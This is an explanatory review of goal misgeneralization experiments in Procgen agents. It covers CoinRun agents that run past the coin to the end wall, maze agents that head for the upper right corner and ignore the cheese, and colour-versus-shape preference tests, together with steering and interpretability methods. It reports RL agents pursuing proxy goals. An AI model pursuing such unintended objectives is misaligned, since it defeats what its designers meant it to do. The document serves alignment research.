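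A run's category can depend on whether the agent samples its actions or always takes the most probable one. An agent without memory that always takes the most probable action will repeat it for as long as the image stays the same, so it can get stuck where a random jump would have freed it. Keshari considers this a plausible reason for some striking results but did not isolate it. The gap between the two methods was even larger in Miner, another Procgen game, than in CoinRun. In Miner, the same networks scored 5.93 when they sampled their actions and 0.60 when they took the most probable one, which is below the floor of 1.17. But sampling can distort a goal test, because a random jump can carry the agent into a coin it wasn't pursuing.

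Many researchers never make this choice deliberately. Keshari examined the code of twelve earlier Procgen projects and found eleven that tested agents on new levels. All eleven sampled actions when testing PPO-style agents, but in nine of them the test code didn't set this explicitly. Trinh and colleagues state that their agent samples its actions. Langosco's team list their training settings but not how their agent chose actions at test time.

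Results also depend on which test levels are drawn, and Procgen draws them at random unless the researcher fixes the seed. When Keshari compared two network designs in Heist on three different draws, the p-value, the probability of a difference that large arising by chance, ranged from 0.028 to 0.27, so a single draw could have made the difference look either significant or negligible. Testing on many levels reduces this problem, but researchers still need to repeat the training. Langosco and colleagues found the same behavior across ten random seeds, whereas Armstrong and colleagues describe training one standard agent.

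### A checklist for a claimed case

- Can the agent solve new levels of the ordinary kind, and clearly beat both random play and a policy that can't see?
- On the altered levels, was the intended goal within reach, using moves the agent had practiced?
- Did the researchers name the proxy and count how often the agent achieves it, as well as how often it misses the intended goal?
- Do the counts of coins, proxy successes, deaths and stuck runs all come from the same altered levels, so that they add up to 100%?
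- How often does an equally skilled agent touch the object when it can't see it?
- Did the researchers choose the action rule and the test levels in advance, and test one fixed version of the network?
- Does the result hold for several separately trained agents?
- If a remedy raises the reward, do the runs show the agent turning toward the object, or only surviving longer?

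## Finding which goal the CoinRun agent learned

An agent that runs past the coin could have learned to keep moving right, to reach the end of the level, or to reach the tall wall there. All three goals produce the same behavior on ordinary levels. Moving the coin doesn't distinguish them either, because the agent can't get past the wall. Armstrong and colleagues filmed an agent jumping against the right wall, and it would behave much the same with any of these goals.

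To tell the candidates apart, Koch and colleagues examined the critic's estimates of future reward and then altered the wall itself.

### What raises the critic's estimate

If the critic had learned to associate the coin with reward, its estimate of future reward would be higher when a coin is in view. For the 2022 paper, Koch and colleagues averaged the critic's output over 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin. The average rose at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference.

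The rise alone is weak evidence, because any critic that predicts reward well must produce it. A player that almost never dies can expect a return of roughly $10 \times 0.999^n$ when it is $n$ steps from the coin. This return is about 7.4 at 300 steps, 9.0 at 100 and 9.9 at 10, before any rescaling of rewards. The estimate should climb along the level whether the critic responds to coins, walls or something else that marks progress. Comparing the estimates with and without a coin is more informative.

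An average can still hide an effect that is small or appears only in certain places. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found such an effect in their own CoinRun agent in *Understanding RL Vision*. The coin is the only reward, so they interpreted the critic's output as a time-discounted probability of completing the level. At one point, this output jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network falsely detected a coin in a curved yellow-brown shape in the background.

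That critic clearly responded to something that looked like a coin. But the shape was next to a wall, and the response might have been weaker elsewhere. The network also had a different design and trained for around 2 billion steps, ten times as many as the agents in the goal tests. The two findings are compatible, and given both, "no discernible difference" is a safer description than "no effect".

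### Reading the attribution maps

An attribution map shows which parts of an image most affect a network's output. Koch and colleagues made theirs from gradients. For each pixel, they calculated how fast the critic's output $V$ would change if the pixel's color changed slightly, then averaged over the three color channels:

$$M_{ij} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{c=1}^{3} \frac{\partial V}{\partial x_{ijc}}$$

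Here $x_{ijc}$ is the brightness of color $c$ at row $i$ and column $j$. They divided each map by its own largest absolute value, blurred it slightly, and shaded positive influence blue and negative influence red. Because of the division, the maps show which objects matter most within an image, but not whether the wall matters more in one image than in another.

The end wall received large attribution on both training and test levels, and the coin, enemies and saws received it occasionally. Koch and colleagues concluded only that the wall appeared more important than the coin, though the coin might still matter somewhat.

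They also warned that the signs in the attribution maps are hard to interpret. A saw can kill the character, so it should lower the critic's estimate, but saws sometimes appeared to raise it. They therefore used only the size of the attribution. A large attribution for the wall shows that the critic is sensitive to the wall, but only the critic's values can show that the estimate rises near it.

Hilton and colleagues had met the same problem, and their best guess was that it arose because coins and long walls both appear at the end of every ordinary level. Suppose the estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Its predictions in training would be about equally good either way, but a map would show the wall raising the estimate in the first case and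 lowering it in the second. Moving the coin would make the predictions differ, because a coin alone would add 1 point in the first case and 3 in the second, and a wall alone would add 1 in the first and subtract 1 in the second.

Gradients also measure only the effect of a tiny change, not what would happen if the whole object disappeared. Hilton's team used integrated gradients, which add up the gradient along a path from zero activity in a hidden layer to the activity that the image produces. The contributions then sum to the full difference in the critic's output between those two points. Even so, some contributions had the wrong sign.

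In 2021 the goal misgeneralization team applied these tools to Hilton's published network on levels with a moved coin. The coin generally no longer received positive attribution, and features that had picked out coins on ordinary levels now mixed them with saws or colored ground. In one episode that the team plotted step by step, the estimate rose far more when the right wall came into view than it did for the coin. Hilton pointed out that the team had used the altered levels both to select the main features and to measure their influence, so a coin feature might still have had some influence but been too weak to be selected.

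*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning (2023)* cites work by Atrey and colleagues, who found that maps of this kind are not enough to explain an agent's behavior and called for counterfactual experiments. Hilton and colleagues ran one on their own agent by editing the network's weights to remove the feature that detected saws. The share of levels lost to saws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while the agent's other abilities hardly changed. When they instead made the saws invisible to the unedited agent, the share was 32.20%, so the network must have had other ways of detecting saws. They made a similar edit for enemies that move left, but not for the coin or the wall.

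In later work on a CoinRun agent, Trinh and colleagues trained an anomaly detector on the activity of the agent's second-to-last layer and had the agent ask for expert help whenever that activity looked unusual. They found no correlation between these requests and the appearance of a coin in the middle of a level. Hilton's team had found a coin feature in an earlier layer of its network, the third of five convolutional layers. One possible explanation is that early layers detect coins and later ones discard the information, but the two teams studied different networks, and neither tested this.

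### A wall the agent can run through

The critic doesn't choose the agent's moves, so its estimates can't establish which goal the agent pursues. In the most direct test in the 2022 paper, Koch and colleagues made the end wall permeable and let the trained agent play. The agent reached the wall in 114 episodes and went through it every time, although the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall.

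The candidate descriptions finally lead to different predictions here:

| What the agent might have learned | Coin moved, wall solid | Wall permeable |
|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | goes to the coin | goes to the coin |
| Be next to the end wall | runs to the wall and stays | stops at the wall, or turns back to it |
| Get as far right as possible | runs to the wall and stays | goes through |
| Habitually press right and avoid hazards | runs into the wall and keeps pushing | goes through |

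"Reach the end of the level" belongs in the second row if "the end" means the wall, and in the third if it means the farthest point the agent can reach. The result counts against the second row.

It is weaker evidence against a goal of just touching the wall, since an agent that runs through a wall also touches it. Training episodes always ended around that point, so the agent never learned what to do next. But this agent has no memory, so it can't record that it has already touched the wall. If it were drawn to walls in general, it should turn back while the wall was still on the screen.

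With no exceptions in 114 episodes, it is possible to put a limit on how common exceptions could be. If the agent failed to go through with probability $p$, and the episodes were independent, the chance of seeing no failures would be $(1-p)^{114}$. This falls to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/114} \approx 0.026$$

So the true rate of exceptions is below about 2.6%, at 95% confidence. This limit applies only to this agent, with this permeable wall, in episodes where the agent reached the wall. An agent trained from a different random seed might behave differently, and running more episodes with the same agent couldn't reveal that.

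### How the actor and the critic can disagree

It seems odd that an agent would run away from the place its own critic rates most highly. But the critic influences the actor only during training, through the advantage. In its simplest form, the advantage of an action that leads from state $s$ to state $s'$ and earns reward $r$ is

$$\hat{A} = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

The version of PPO used here sums such terms over the following steps, multiplying the weight by $\gamma\lambda \approx 0.95$ at each step. Koch and colleagues did not test the rest of this explanation, but it follows from how PPO works.

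If the critic estimates progress only from the wall, it will still rate moves to the right favorably on an ordinary level, because they bring the wall closer. The actor receives a number rating each move, but no information about which object raised the critic's estimate. A critic that relied on the coin instead would train the actor in nearly the same way, because the coin and wall come into view together.

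Once the critic predicts well, $V$ is about 9.9 ten steps from the coin, and a correct step to the right has an advantage close to zero. A step that leaves the agent where it was has an advantage of $0.999 \times 9.9 - 9.9$, or about $-0.01$. Pressing right therefore remains the better choice all the way to the coin.

*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) gives both of PPO's training objectives, each of which is an average over play that the current policy has just produced. The wall was solid throughout training, so the agent never reached the far side. PPO therefore never calculated an advantage for going through the wall or corrected the critic's estimates for the space beyond it. The actor's and critic's outputs in that space are a side effect of training elsewhere.

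Training with a permeable wall might have made the policy and the critic agree. For example, if the critic's estimate were 9.9 just in front of the wall and 7 just behind it (invented numbers), going through would have an advantage of $0.999 \times 7 - 9.9$, or about $-2.9$, and PPO would make the move less likely. If the agent went through anyway and later came back for a coin, the critic would also learn the actual value of being on the far side.

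The actor and the critic also need different information from the screen. Garcin's team illustrate this with an agent that accepts or rejects parts on an assembly line. The actor only has to choose the right action for the current part, so it can treat all acceptable parts as the same. The critic has to predict the total reward still to come, which depends on the parts that remain. In CoinRun, "right" is often the correct action at both the start and the end of a level, so the actor has little need to tell these apart. The critic must do so because the coin is much closer at the end. A tall wall is a useful landmark for the critic but may not affect which action the actor should choose.

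Garcin and colleagues measured such differences in PPO agents trained on Procgen. They compared agents whose actor and critic share a network with agents that have a separate network for each. Compared with the shared network, the critic's own network carried 35% more information about which training level the agent was in, and the actor's carried 20% less. The actor's network also carried 23% more information about which action the agent had just taken, and the critic's carried 48% less. The CoinRun agent is a less extreme case because its actor and critic start from the same features and can differ only in how they use them.

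### A goal or a habit

The wall test doesn't distinguish between the last two rows of the table. An agent whose goal is to get as far right as possible would go through the wall, and so would one that only has a habit of pressing right when no hazard is near. The habit would have to be sophisticated, since the agent times its jumps and avoids moving enemies, but it wouldn't need to involve a destination.

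*The Reasons that Agents Act (2024)* offers a formal test of intention. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if it would have changed its behavior had the outcome been guaranteed anyway. The paper applies the test to the published CoinRun results. The standard agent doesn't change its behavior when the coin is guaranteed, so it didn't intend to get the coin, whereas an agent trained with coins in many places does change its behavior, so it did intend to get it. The paper doesn't extend this reasoning to the wall, but an agent that has reached the wall and keeps running as before probably wasn't running in order to reach it. The test can't yet be applied to "being far right", because nobody has observed how the agent behaves when that outcome is guaranteed.

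The working definition of goal misgeneralization may not require settling whether the agent is trying to reach the right end of the level or just has a habit of pressing right, because "it moves right" helps predict its path and that is enough for a behavioral objective. The difference matters for predicting what the agent will do in a level where pressing right doesn't lead right. If the only way forward begins with a short walk to the left and up a ledge, an agent trying to reach the right end should take the detour, while an agent with a habit of pressing right should push against the obstacle until time runs out.

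Brown and Young tested this idea more cleanly by giving their maze agents pairs of objects to choose between. Such choices are easy to set up in mazes because agents there practice moving in every direction. A CoinRun agent has had little reason to practice walking left, so if it didn't take the detour, the cause could be a habit of pressing right or a lack of skill.

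## Maze with the cheese in one corner

A maze avoids the detour problem, because the route to almost any square includes stretches in the wrong direction. In Maze, another Procgen game, the agent steers a mouse from the bottom left corner through corridors to a piece of cheese. The agent sees the whole maze at every step, so the cheese can't scroll out of view as the coin does in CoinRun. Nothing in the game can kill the mouse, so an agent that misses the cheese has either gone somewhere else or got stuck.

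The game builds each maze with Kruskal's algorithm, which removes walls in random order but skips any whose removal would create a loop. As a result, there is exactly one direct route between any two open squares. Mazes range from 3×3 to 25×25 squares. The mouse earns 10 points for reaching the cheese, which ends the episode.

### From a green arrow to a piece of cheese

The idea for the experiment came from Evan Hubinger, lead author of the paper on mesa-optimization, who in 2019 called for a clear demonstration of what was later called goal misgeneralization. Hubinger imagined training an agent to reach the end of small mazes, where a green arrow always marks the end, and then placing it in a larger maze with the arrow somewhere else. The agent might get lost, find its way to the end as intended, or navigate competently to the arrow. One reader of the proposal was unsure whether the arrow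 or the end was the real goal.

Hubinger also saw that such a demonstration could be trivial. If a designer makes two goals exactly equivalent in training, nobody should be surprised when the agent learns the unintended one. He therefore asked for an environment with many proxies that are hard or impossible to distinguish from the real goal in training.

Langosco and colleagues reversed the roles in the example, making the object (the cheese) the intended goal and the place the proxy. They also kept the range of maze sizes the same. Rohin Shah, who had drafted a similar proposal, had warned that enlarging the maze at test time would probably make the agent fail outright, which would have been a capability failure.

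In training, the cheese was always in the upper right corner of the maze. In the test it could be anywhere, but the agent ignored it and went to the upper right corner. This failure is open to the same objection as the CoinRun result, because going to the corner was a correct solution to every maze the agent had trained on. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later rebuilt the task as a simpler grid world.

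### Cheese anywhere in a corner region

David Krueger proposed a second experiment that partly answers that objection. Langosco's team trained agents with the cheese at a random spot inside a square region in the upper right corner, and varied the region's side length from 1 to 16 between agents. They then tested every agent on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere.

Test reward rose as the region grew, but the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, which the researchers found somewhat surprising. By then, training penalized agents that only sought the corner. In the 5×5 corner of a large maze, roughly 16 squares are open, so the cheese is in the corner square in only about one maze in 16. An agent that went to the corner and stopped there would reach the cheese on the way in some mazes and miss it in the others.

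However, the penalty doesn't affect an agent that heads for the upper right and turns toward the cheese only once it is close. That agent collects the cheese in every training maze, whatever the size of the region. Enlarging the region rules out going to the corner square as a complete solution, but it doesn't rule out this mixed strategy until the region covers most of the maze. Even a 16×16 region covers only 41% of a 25×25 maze.

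Some of the rise in test reward would occur even if the agents' goals did not change, because a larger training region contains more of the places where the test cheese can lie. A region of side 15, for example, covers every maze up to 15×15, so those mazes are ordinary training mazes. Testing how an agent's goal generalizes requires mazes where the cheese is outside the training region and away from the route to the corner.

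### The decision square

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, did this for the network trained with a 5×5 region and then examined its inner workings. This 5×5 agent is a different network from the fixed-corner agent and behaves differently.

In many mazes the cheese lies on the way to the corner, so an agent seeking either one would collect the cheese. The informative mazes have a decision square, where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. Mini's team sampled 10,000 mazes and ran the agent once in each. They discarded mazes without a decision square and mazes with the cheese in the 5×5 corner, because these gave no useful evidence about the agent's goal. That left 5,239 mazes.

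In the remaining mazes, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Always predicting that it would reach the cheese is therefore 71.4% accurate, so that is the baseline for other predictions to beat.

The team then tried to predict the outcome from distances in the maze, using logistic regression. This method finds weights $b_0, \dots, b_3$ that turn three distances into a probability:

$$P(\text{reaches cheese}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1 d_1 + b_2 d_2 + b_3 d_3)}}$$

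All three weights were negative, which means that a greater distance makes the agent less likely to reach the cheese. On mazes not used in the fitting, 82.4% of the predictions were right, which is a little over a third fewer errors than the baseline made.

| Distance | Accuracy using it alone | Accuracy using only the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese to top right square, in a straight line | 77.3% | 75.9% |
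| Decision square to cheese, in steps | 75.4% | 81.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, in a straight line | 76.1% | 81.7% |

The distance between the cheese and the corner matters most. Turner, Grietzer, Mini and colleagues (2023) illustrate this with two mazes in a forum post also titled *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*. In one maze, the mouse detours four squares to fetch cheese near the corner. In the other, it passes by cheese that is only two squares off its route but farther from the corner.

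In that pair of mazes, the agent makes a four-square detour but skips a two-square one, which lost skill can't explain. Lost skill could explain the effect of step distance alone, because an agent that sometimes takes a wrong turn will fail more often on long routes. However, the 28.6% of runs that missed the cheese include some mazes where the agent reached neither the cheese nor the corner, and the regression groups those runs with the rest.

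### What visual closeness did

The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese is the most theoretically interesting variable. In a maze with walls, this distance should not matter to an agent that wants its reward soon, because only the number of steps delays the reward. Yet the agent was more drawn to cheese that was closer in a straight line, even after the regression controlled for the number of steps. Mini and colleagues describe the pursuit of cheese as "perceptually activated" by visual proximity.

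Turner had proposed testing for this effect before the project began. It follows from shard theory, which describes a trained network as a collection of drives that different situations switch on. Under the competing view, the agent assigns fixed values to the cheese and the corner, discounts each by the time needed to reach it, and picks the better one. Such an agent should treat two mazes alike if they differ only in how near the cheese looks.

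The evidence that straight-line distance has an effect is weaker than the evidence for the other two distances. In these mazes, straight-line distance and the number of steps have a correlation of 0.886, so their effects are hard to separate with a regression. Dropping straight-line distance lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, but did not lower it at all when the team repeated the regression on a second batch of 10,000 runs.

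Mini's team also ran the regression on 13 networks trained with region sizes from 3 to 15, using about 550 mazes for each. Step distance and the distance from cheese to corner had negative weights in all 13. The weight for visual distance was negative in nine, zero in three and positive in one. The team also tested step distance more directly by comparing mazes with the same straight-line distances but different path lengths to the cheese. The agent was far less likely to go for the cheese when the path was longer. The team suspects that step distance and visual distance both matter, but is more cautious about visual distance.

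The consistent weight on the distance from cheese to corner agrees with the region-size experiment, in which location still influenced the networks trained with the largest regions.

### Eleven channels that track the cheese

The 5×5 agent's behavior shows that it responds to cheese. To find out how, Mini's team looked inside the network, which has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters. Each layer produces a stack of grids called channels, and each number in a grid is an activation. A channel is roughly a map of the screen, with high values wherever some pattern appears. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels of 16×16 activations, or 32,768 in all.

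Grietzer noticed that one of these channels, number 55, had positive values at the cheese and negative values elsewhere. When the researchers moved the cheese, the positive values moved with it. Checking by eye, they found 11 channels that tracked the cheese this way.

A channel can track the cheese without affecting what the agent does. The team therefore tested the channels by resampling, which takes four steps:

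1. Run the network on a second maze and save the activations of the 11 channels.
2. Run the network on the original maze, but stop halfway.
3. Overwrite the 11 channels with the saved activations.
4. Let the network finish, and see whether its most probable action has changed.

If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, swapping in their activations from another maze should change nothing when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, even if the walls differ. When the cheese is elsewhere in the other maze, the agent should act as if the cheese were there. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the most probable action at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

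The gap between 40% and 11% shows that the cheese position encoded in these channels influences the agent's choice. The 11% shows that the channels also encode something else, since it would have been zero if they encoded only the cheese's position.

The team also averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes, with less impressive results. For the 11 cheese-tracking channels, the average change was 1.26% with the cheese in a random place and 0.88% with the cheese in the same place. For 11 other channels chosen at random, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%. As expected, the position of the cheese mattered only for the cheese-tracking channels, but the difference was small. One likely reason is that most squares are in corridors, where there is only one sensible way to go.

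The agent showed the same bias with fake cheese as with real cheese. When the saved activations came from a maze with the cheese near the upper right, the agent went to that spot. When they came from a maze with the cheese in the bottom right, it usually still went to the upper right.

### Redirecting the agent with one number

Next, the researchers set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5 at the grid point corresponding to a target square, without using the second maze. The mouse often went to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. Changing one of 32,768 activations could therefore redirect the agent without further training.

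It did not work everywhere. To measure how well it worked, the team took the direct path from the start to each square, multiplied the probabilities of the $t$ correct moves along it, and took the $t$-th root:

$$P_{\text{path}} = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

Here $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability that the agent makes the correct move $a_i$ from square $s_i$. The root makes scores comparable between long and short paths. For example, a two-step path with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 scores 0.6.

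In 13×13 mazes without cheese, the average score over all squares was 0.647 when the team edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. These scores are per step, so a score of 0.65 corresponds to about a 1% chance of walking ten steps without a wrong move. The edits worked less well the farther a square was from the route between the start and the upper right corner.

Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must have ways of tracking cheese beyond the 11 channels.

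The team also found a way to make the agent less likely to go toward the cheese. They ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese, with the mouse at the starting square, and called the difference in activations the cheese vector. In 100 mazes, subtracting this fixed vector at every step greatly reduced the probability that the agent turned toward the cheese at the decision square. Adding the vector had no effect.

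The cheese vector probably works by keeping the network from detecting the cheese. In many mazes, the vector made the agent behave just as it did when there was no cheese, and a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same position. If the vector instead reduced the agent's general tendency to seek cheese, its effect should not depend on where the cheese is.

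Turner and colleagues called the 11 channels part of the agent's motivation to seek cheese. A reader asked why they weren't just the agent's belief about where the cheese is, since that is what should change when the cheese moves. The reply was that "motivation" is shorthand for whatever part of the computation draws the agent to a spot that tracks the cheese, so changing the apparent position counts as changing the motivation. The two descriptions are compatible under this definition, but the experiments better support the reader's narrower one. They show that the network registers where the cheese is and uses that information, but not how later layers weigh it against the corner.

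### A signal that changes its meaning

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* (2023), a separate study of the same 5×5 agent, focuses on channel 121 in the last convolutional layer, near the network's output. High activity in this channel makes the agent go up, which partly explains its behavior.

In mazes like those used in training, strong activity in the channel almost always means the cheese is up as well. When the cheese is outside the 5×5 corner, the channel's activity often indicates the route to the upper right instead. At decision squares in 25×25 mazes where the channel was strongly active, the agent still went up about 95% of the time, but it usually didn't find the cheese.

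The study tested whether the channel causes this behavior by setting it to zero in 1,000 mazes of 15×15 squares with the cheese in the bottom right corner, where going up is rarely useful. The agent then found the cheese in 52% of mazes, up from 40%. The channel had evidently been pushing the agent away from the cheese. The result is weaker evidence about the agent's goal than about the direction it tends to move, since weakening any upward push should help when the cheese is at the bottom.

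Agents with more targets to choose from may choose differently. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a follow-up with several targets in each maze, reports that the network selects among them by spatial gating rather than through specialized channels. In spatial gating, strongly negative activations mark regions of interest.

### Which agents ignore the cheese

The fixed-corner agent appears to ignore the cheese. Mini's team found that the networks trained with region sizes 1 and 2 did not pursue cheese outside the 5×5 corner, so they left those networks out of the regressions. Nobody has reported searching the fixed-corner network for channels that track the cheese, so it may detect the cheese without using it.

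The description is wrong for the 5×5 agent. Its network represents the cheese's position in at least 11 channels, that information affects its moves, and it reaches the cheese in most of the mazes where it has to choose. When it doesn't go to the cheese, the cause can't be a general inability to detect it.

The change probably comes between region sizes 2 and 3 because of how the mazes are laid out. A 2×2 region has at most three open squares (the corner and the two squares next to it). The mouse has to enter the corner through one of those two, so if it walks to the corner, it misses the cheese only when the cheese is in the other, one step from the corner. From size 3 on, the cheese can be on a side branch, and an agent has to find it there to earn the full reward.

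The 5×5 agent also fits the working definition of goal misgeneralization less well, because "reach the corner" predicts the wrong destination in most of the forced-choice mazes. Turner and colleagues at first expected a cheese goal and a corner goal, and treated the mazes that fit neither as exceptions. They later called this a mistake and concluded that the agent's goals were richer than those two. An observer can still predict much of the agent's behavior, but needs to know where the cheese is relative to both the mouse and the corner.

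## Maze with a choice between color and shape

In the CoinRun and cheese maze tests, the agent could go to either an object or a place, and it mostly went to the place. Koch and Langosco's team then built a second maze test in which the agent has to choose between two visible features, color and shape, and position favors neither option.

In the 2022 version of the test, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line placed anywhere in a Procgen maze. In the test mazes, they replaced the yellow line with a yellow gem and a red line in random places. The agent took the gem in 89% of 102 runs, not counting those in which it had to cross one object to reach the other.

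The 2021 preprint describes the test with different objects. The agent trained on a yellow gem and then had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always went to the star, though it occasionally got stuck in a corner. The agents therefore favored color over shape with both sets of objects.

### Whether the gem is a mistake

In CoinRun, the reward still determines what the agent should do after researchers move the coin. In the maze experiment, the reward is for reaching a yellow line, so it doesn't determine what the agent should do in a maze without one. Taking the yellow gem is goal misgeneralization if the designer wanted the agent to reach lines, but correct generalization if the designer wanted it to reach yellow things. Koch and colleagues call their result a failure only if the agent is meant to collect lines.

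The objection that training left the goal underspecified is therefore even stronger here than in CoinRun. But the test can still show which feature this kind of training favors and whether the agent keeps its skill while following it.

### Lines the agent could not see

Karolis Ramanauskas and Özgür Şimşek of the University of Bath studied the result in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. They first repeated the experiment with the original code and settings, and their agents also reliably went for the gem across several random seeds. They then found a problem with the images.

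The game draws each level at 512×512 pixels and shrinks it to 64×64 for the agent, so each square in a 25×25 maze is only two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, the line vanished in about half and the gem in about a fifth. When either object was still visible, it was one to four colored pixels. The gem was also a slightly different shade of yellow from the training line, and the red line had a few yellow pixels on it.

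Ramanauskas and Şimşek consider the original result relatively weak because the agent couldn't see the red line half the time. A rough calculation suggests that the missing lines can't account for the whole result. It assumes that the two objects vanish independently. An agent with no preference, going to whichever object it saw and choosing evenly when it saw both or neither, would take the gem in about 65% of runs, well short of the original 89%. An agent that went for every gem it could see, and otherwise found either object equally often, would take the gem in about 90%.

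The preference for the gem was therefore probably real. It is less clear whether this was a preference for color over shape, because a line and a gem look similar when each is only a few pixels.

### A thousand agents in a smaller maze

To remove these problems, Ramanauskas and Şimşek redrew the objects in pure colors and made every maze 5×5 squares, so that the shapes were large enough to see on the screen. They also removed dead ends, so that the agent could always reach one object without crossing the other, and ended the episode when it touched either. A training run now took about 40 minutes of GPU time instead of 40 hours. They trained more than 1,000 agents and tested them in over 10 million episodes.

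The researchers measured skill by episode length. Success rate would barely separate trained agents from random ones, because the maze is so small that even a random agent usually reaches an object before the 500-step limit. A trained agent takes 4 steps on average and a random one takes 96. The average can be misleading if an agent solves most mazes quickly but gets stuck in the others. For example, an agent that takes 4 steps in 60% of mazes and runs out of time in the rest averages about 200 steps. The researchers report that this rarely happened.

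The researchers measured preference by which object the agent reached first. To estimate how often the agent would reach an object it was ignoring, they paired a yellow line with an invisible object. The agent stepped on the invisible object about 20% of the time on its way to the line. An agent that fully prefers one object would therefore reach it first about 80% of the time, and an indifferent agent would do so 50% of the time.

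The first agent they trained preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment. They then trained 100 agents that differed only in random seed, which set the initial weights and the training levels, and tested each on the same 1,000 new mazes. Most kept their skill and strongly preferred the gem, but several others that kept their skill had no preference.

An agent that takes the gem half the time isn't necessarily choosing at random. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn and colleagues found that agents in a simple underspecified environment generally pursued a mixture of goals, often for no apparent reason. They suggest that subtle features of the environment decide which goal an agent pursues. If so, the agent might quite predictably take the gem in some mazes and the line in others.

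### Yellow is red plus green

A pixel consists of three numbers from 0 to 255, for the brightness of red, green and blue. The agent receives these as three separate grids, called color channels. Yellow is full red and full green with no blue, so it has no channel of its own.

| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training goal) | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Yellow gem | 255 | 255 | 0 |
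| Red line | 255 | 0 | 0 |
| Green line | 0 | 255 | 0 |
| Blue line | 0 | 0 | 255 |

In training, an agent can find the yellow line using only the red or only the green channel, and it earns the same reward either way. These two kinds of agent behave differently when they must choose between a green line and a yellow gem on a black background. An agent that uses only the red channel can't see the green line, so it goes to the gem. An agent that uses only the green channel sees both objects equally brightly and goes to the line, which has the familiar shape. The first agent seems to choose by color and the second by shape, although they may differ only in which channel they learned to use.

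Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested the idea by replacing the red line with a green one for the same 100 agents. Most kept their skill, but many now preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. With a blue line, some agents lost skill.

The difference between the results for red and green lines was puzzling, since yellow contains red and green equally. The researchers suspected that the background textures caused it, because their colors are unevenly spread over the three color channels, which could make the line easier to find in one channel than another. They trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, and the results for red and green lines were much more similar. When these agents chose between a red line and a green line, they split about evenly, and many had no strong preference, as expected if they had learned to use both channels.

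If the choice of channel explains the apparent choice between color and shape, agents that prefer the green line to the red line should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. A regression across the 100 agents showed this pattern, with one preference accounting for 56% of the variation in the other ($R^2 = 0.56$). The researchers had expected a closer fit. Sampling error can't explain much of the remaining variation, because testing each agent on 1,000 mazes measures each preference to within about 3 percentage points.

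Shape probably explains part of the remainder. The green line and the yellow gem are equally bright in the green channel, so an agent that responded only to green brightness would not favor the line. One agent, named Agent-8894 after its random seed, preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that it may have learned to prefer the line's shape and, less strongly, the color green.

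Another experiment fits the channel explanation poorly. The researchers trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red channel shows the goal. They expected no goal misgeneralization because the agents had just one channel to learn from. But when the agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, they split roughly evenly. The researchers say they can't explain why.

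A possible explanation is that training leaves an agent's response to the unused channels to chance. The yellow line adds green to the familiar red, which might attract some agents and repel others. Results from the same agents give this some support. When offered a red line and a blue or green one, some chose the red line more than 80% of the time, which suggests that they were avoiding the other line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek speculate that these agents mistook the unfamiliar line for a wall.

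### When a goal and a skill share one cause

These experiments make it harder to distinguish lost skill from a wrong goal, because an agent has to recognize its target to navigate to it. An agent that detects its target through a single color channel will seem to have a different goal if the test includes another object that is bright in that channel. If neither object appears in that channel, the same flaw in its vision will make the agent wander and look incompetent.

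On gray backgrounds, which make the lines visible in all three channels, the difference between red and green lines disappeared, but the agents lost much more skill. When both objects were invisible, some agents still needed only 38 steps on average, compared with 96 for random movement. These agents must have learned some way of searching the maze that works without a visible target, so an agent can retain considerable skill without pursuing any object it recognizes.

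The short-episode evidence is therefore strongest for agents that take about 4 steps whichever object they choose. Two such agents with opposite preferences clearly differ in what they pursue, not just in how well they move.

### One agent in 512

To look for rarer differences, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. White is bright in all three color channels, so there are more ways to learn the task. Again, the agents differed only in their random seed. They gave each agent 11 different choices between two objects, with 1,000 mazes per choice, and searched the results for unusual behavior.

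Agent-439 was the only one of the 512 agents that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was also highly capable. Agent-2875 did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue, but strongly favored purple lines. Two agents seemed to ignore the blue channel, since they didn't prefer the white line they had trained on to a yellow one. Agent-2505 had no color preference in any test and was highly capable in all of them.

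A single case gives only a rough idea of how common such agents are, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. The researchers also looked through many measurements for anything odd, so finding some outliers isn't surprising. But with 1,000 mazes per choice, Agent-439's strong preference can't be a sampling accident.

Langosco and colleagues found the same CoinRun behavior across ten seeds, which is good evidence of what usually happens. But if one agent in 512 behaved differently, ten training runs would have only about a 2% chance of producing such an agent. A 95% chance would require roughly 1,500 runs.

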